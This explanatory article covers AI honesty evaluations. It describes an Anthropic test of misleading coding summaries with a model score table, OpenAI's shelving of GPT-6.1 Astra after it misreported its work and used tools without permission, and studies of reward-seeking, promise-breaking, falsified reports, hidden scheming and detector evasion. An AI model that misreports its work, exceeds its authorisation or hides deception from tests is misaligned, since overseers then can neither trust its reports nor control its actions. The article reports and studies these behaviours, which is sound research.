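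One of Anthropic's tests for Mythos 5 gives a model a record of programming work with obvious failures, such as failing tests or features the model never built, and asks it to summarise what it has done. The records come from earlier training runs in which the model misled the user in its final summary, so other models are probably prone to doing the same. Some of the requests begin by praising the work. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failures.

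Most earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Opus 4.8 gave them much less often. Mythos 5 was slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than the other versions. All the models received the same records and requests, so the differences came from the models. The test doesn't measure how often Claude misleads programmers in practice, because Anthropic chose unusually tempting records, but Anthropic expects the models to rank the same way in real use.

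No version was consistently the most honest on other tests. The table adds other versions to the earlier results on missing tools, missing references and the harder persona test. For missing tools and missing references, a higher score means the version made things up less often.

| Model | Missing tool | Missing reference | Admitted being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | left out | left out | 62% |
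| Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% | 59% |
| Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% | 71% |
| Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% | 58% |

The table leaves out two scores for Opus 4.6. Anthropic built the missing-tool test from cases this model had failed, so including its score would make the comparison unfair. For the other test, Anthropic doesn't report the model's score in its text. The first two tests used 500 prompts each, so a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

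Mythos Preview scored best in two columns and lowest in the third. Opus 4.7 was good at noticing that something was missing but was the least likely to admit to being an AI. A developer who improves one kind of honesty may not improve the others, and a user who moves to a newer model may find it more honest about its programming but less honest about an attachment it never received.

### The model OpenAI shelved

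OpenAI had a clearer setback in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had misrepresented its programming work much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 28 September the company said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October for ChatGPT and the programming assistant Codex.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests and wasn't honest with testers about what it had and hadn't done. It also used outside tools and services without asking for permission. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.

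Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new version was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its limits while still getting it to push through obstacles. This resembles the experiments in which rewarding completed tasks also taught models to break rules and hide it, but OpenAI hasn't established the cause, and none of these accounts gives a rate of deception for either version.

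OpenAI plans to investigate the cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Keeping the base model suggests that OpenAI expects to fix the problem in the later stages of training. A more honest next version would show that those stages can correct the fault, but not that they caused it. To find where the fault began, OpenAI could run the same deception tests on copies of GPT-6.1 Astra saved at different points in training.

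### Honesty, test recognition or concealment

A model that does better on honesty tests may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognize when it is being tested or to mislead without being detected. OpenAI acknowledges that training that stops a model from scheming and training that only teaches it to hide its scheming would look the same from outside.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took copies of o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents about what earns a reward. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants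 the task finished by any means.

Next, they gave the models a programming task that required a restricted tool. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise. If H is the share of runs in which the model stays honest, the effect of its belief about the grader is

H(grader rewards honesty) − H(grader rewards completion).

A model that is honest whatever the grader wants would score 0, one that always follows the grader would score 1, and one that follows OpenAI's leadership instead would score below 0. The difference was small for the early copy of o3 and large for the late one. The same happened in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

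The method also gave sensible results on other models. Redwood Research had trained a version of GPT-OSS 120B to hack its rewards, and this version followed the grader's preferences on programming style much more closely than the unmodified model did. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. A Kimi model with weaker training in hacking changed far less, as Redwood had expected.

Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a model whose honesty depends heavily on whether it believes honesty earns a reward. These copies of o3 had no safety training, so the result doesn't show that the anti-scheming training had that effect, but it makes the possibility harder to dismiss. Deception fell by half in realistic conversations, which is better evidence of real improvement than the much larger fall in artificial tests.

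It also affects how to interpret confessions. A model that pursues only reward has a reason to confess honestly while a judge is scoring its confessions, but it might stop if it believed nobody was scoring them. OpenAI could check this by using the same kind of invented documents to convince one copy of the confession-trained model that its confessions no longer earn reward.

Concealment depends partly on how developers train a model. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) examined training that penalises a model for lies that a detector catches. Deception fell when the detector caught a high proportion of lies, the training used answers that didn't come from the current model, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Under other conditions, the model could learn to evade the detector instead.

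The models Wang and colleagues studied were not good at concealing their lies. When the researchers quoted a model's own answers back to it and asked whether they contained falsehoods, it distinguished lies from honest answers with an average AUC of 0.82, or 0.88 after honesty training and with a suitable prompt. This included models trained to lie, which had learned to give false answers in particular situations but not to defend those answers when asked about them in another context. Wang and colleagues made little effort to train models to keep up a lie across contexts, so a more consistent liar might conceal its lies better.
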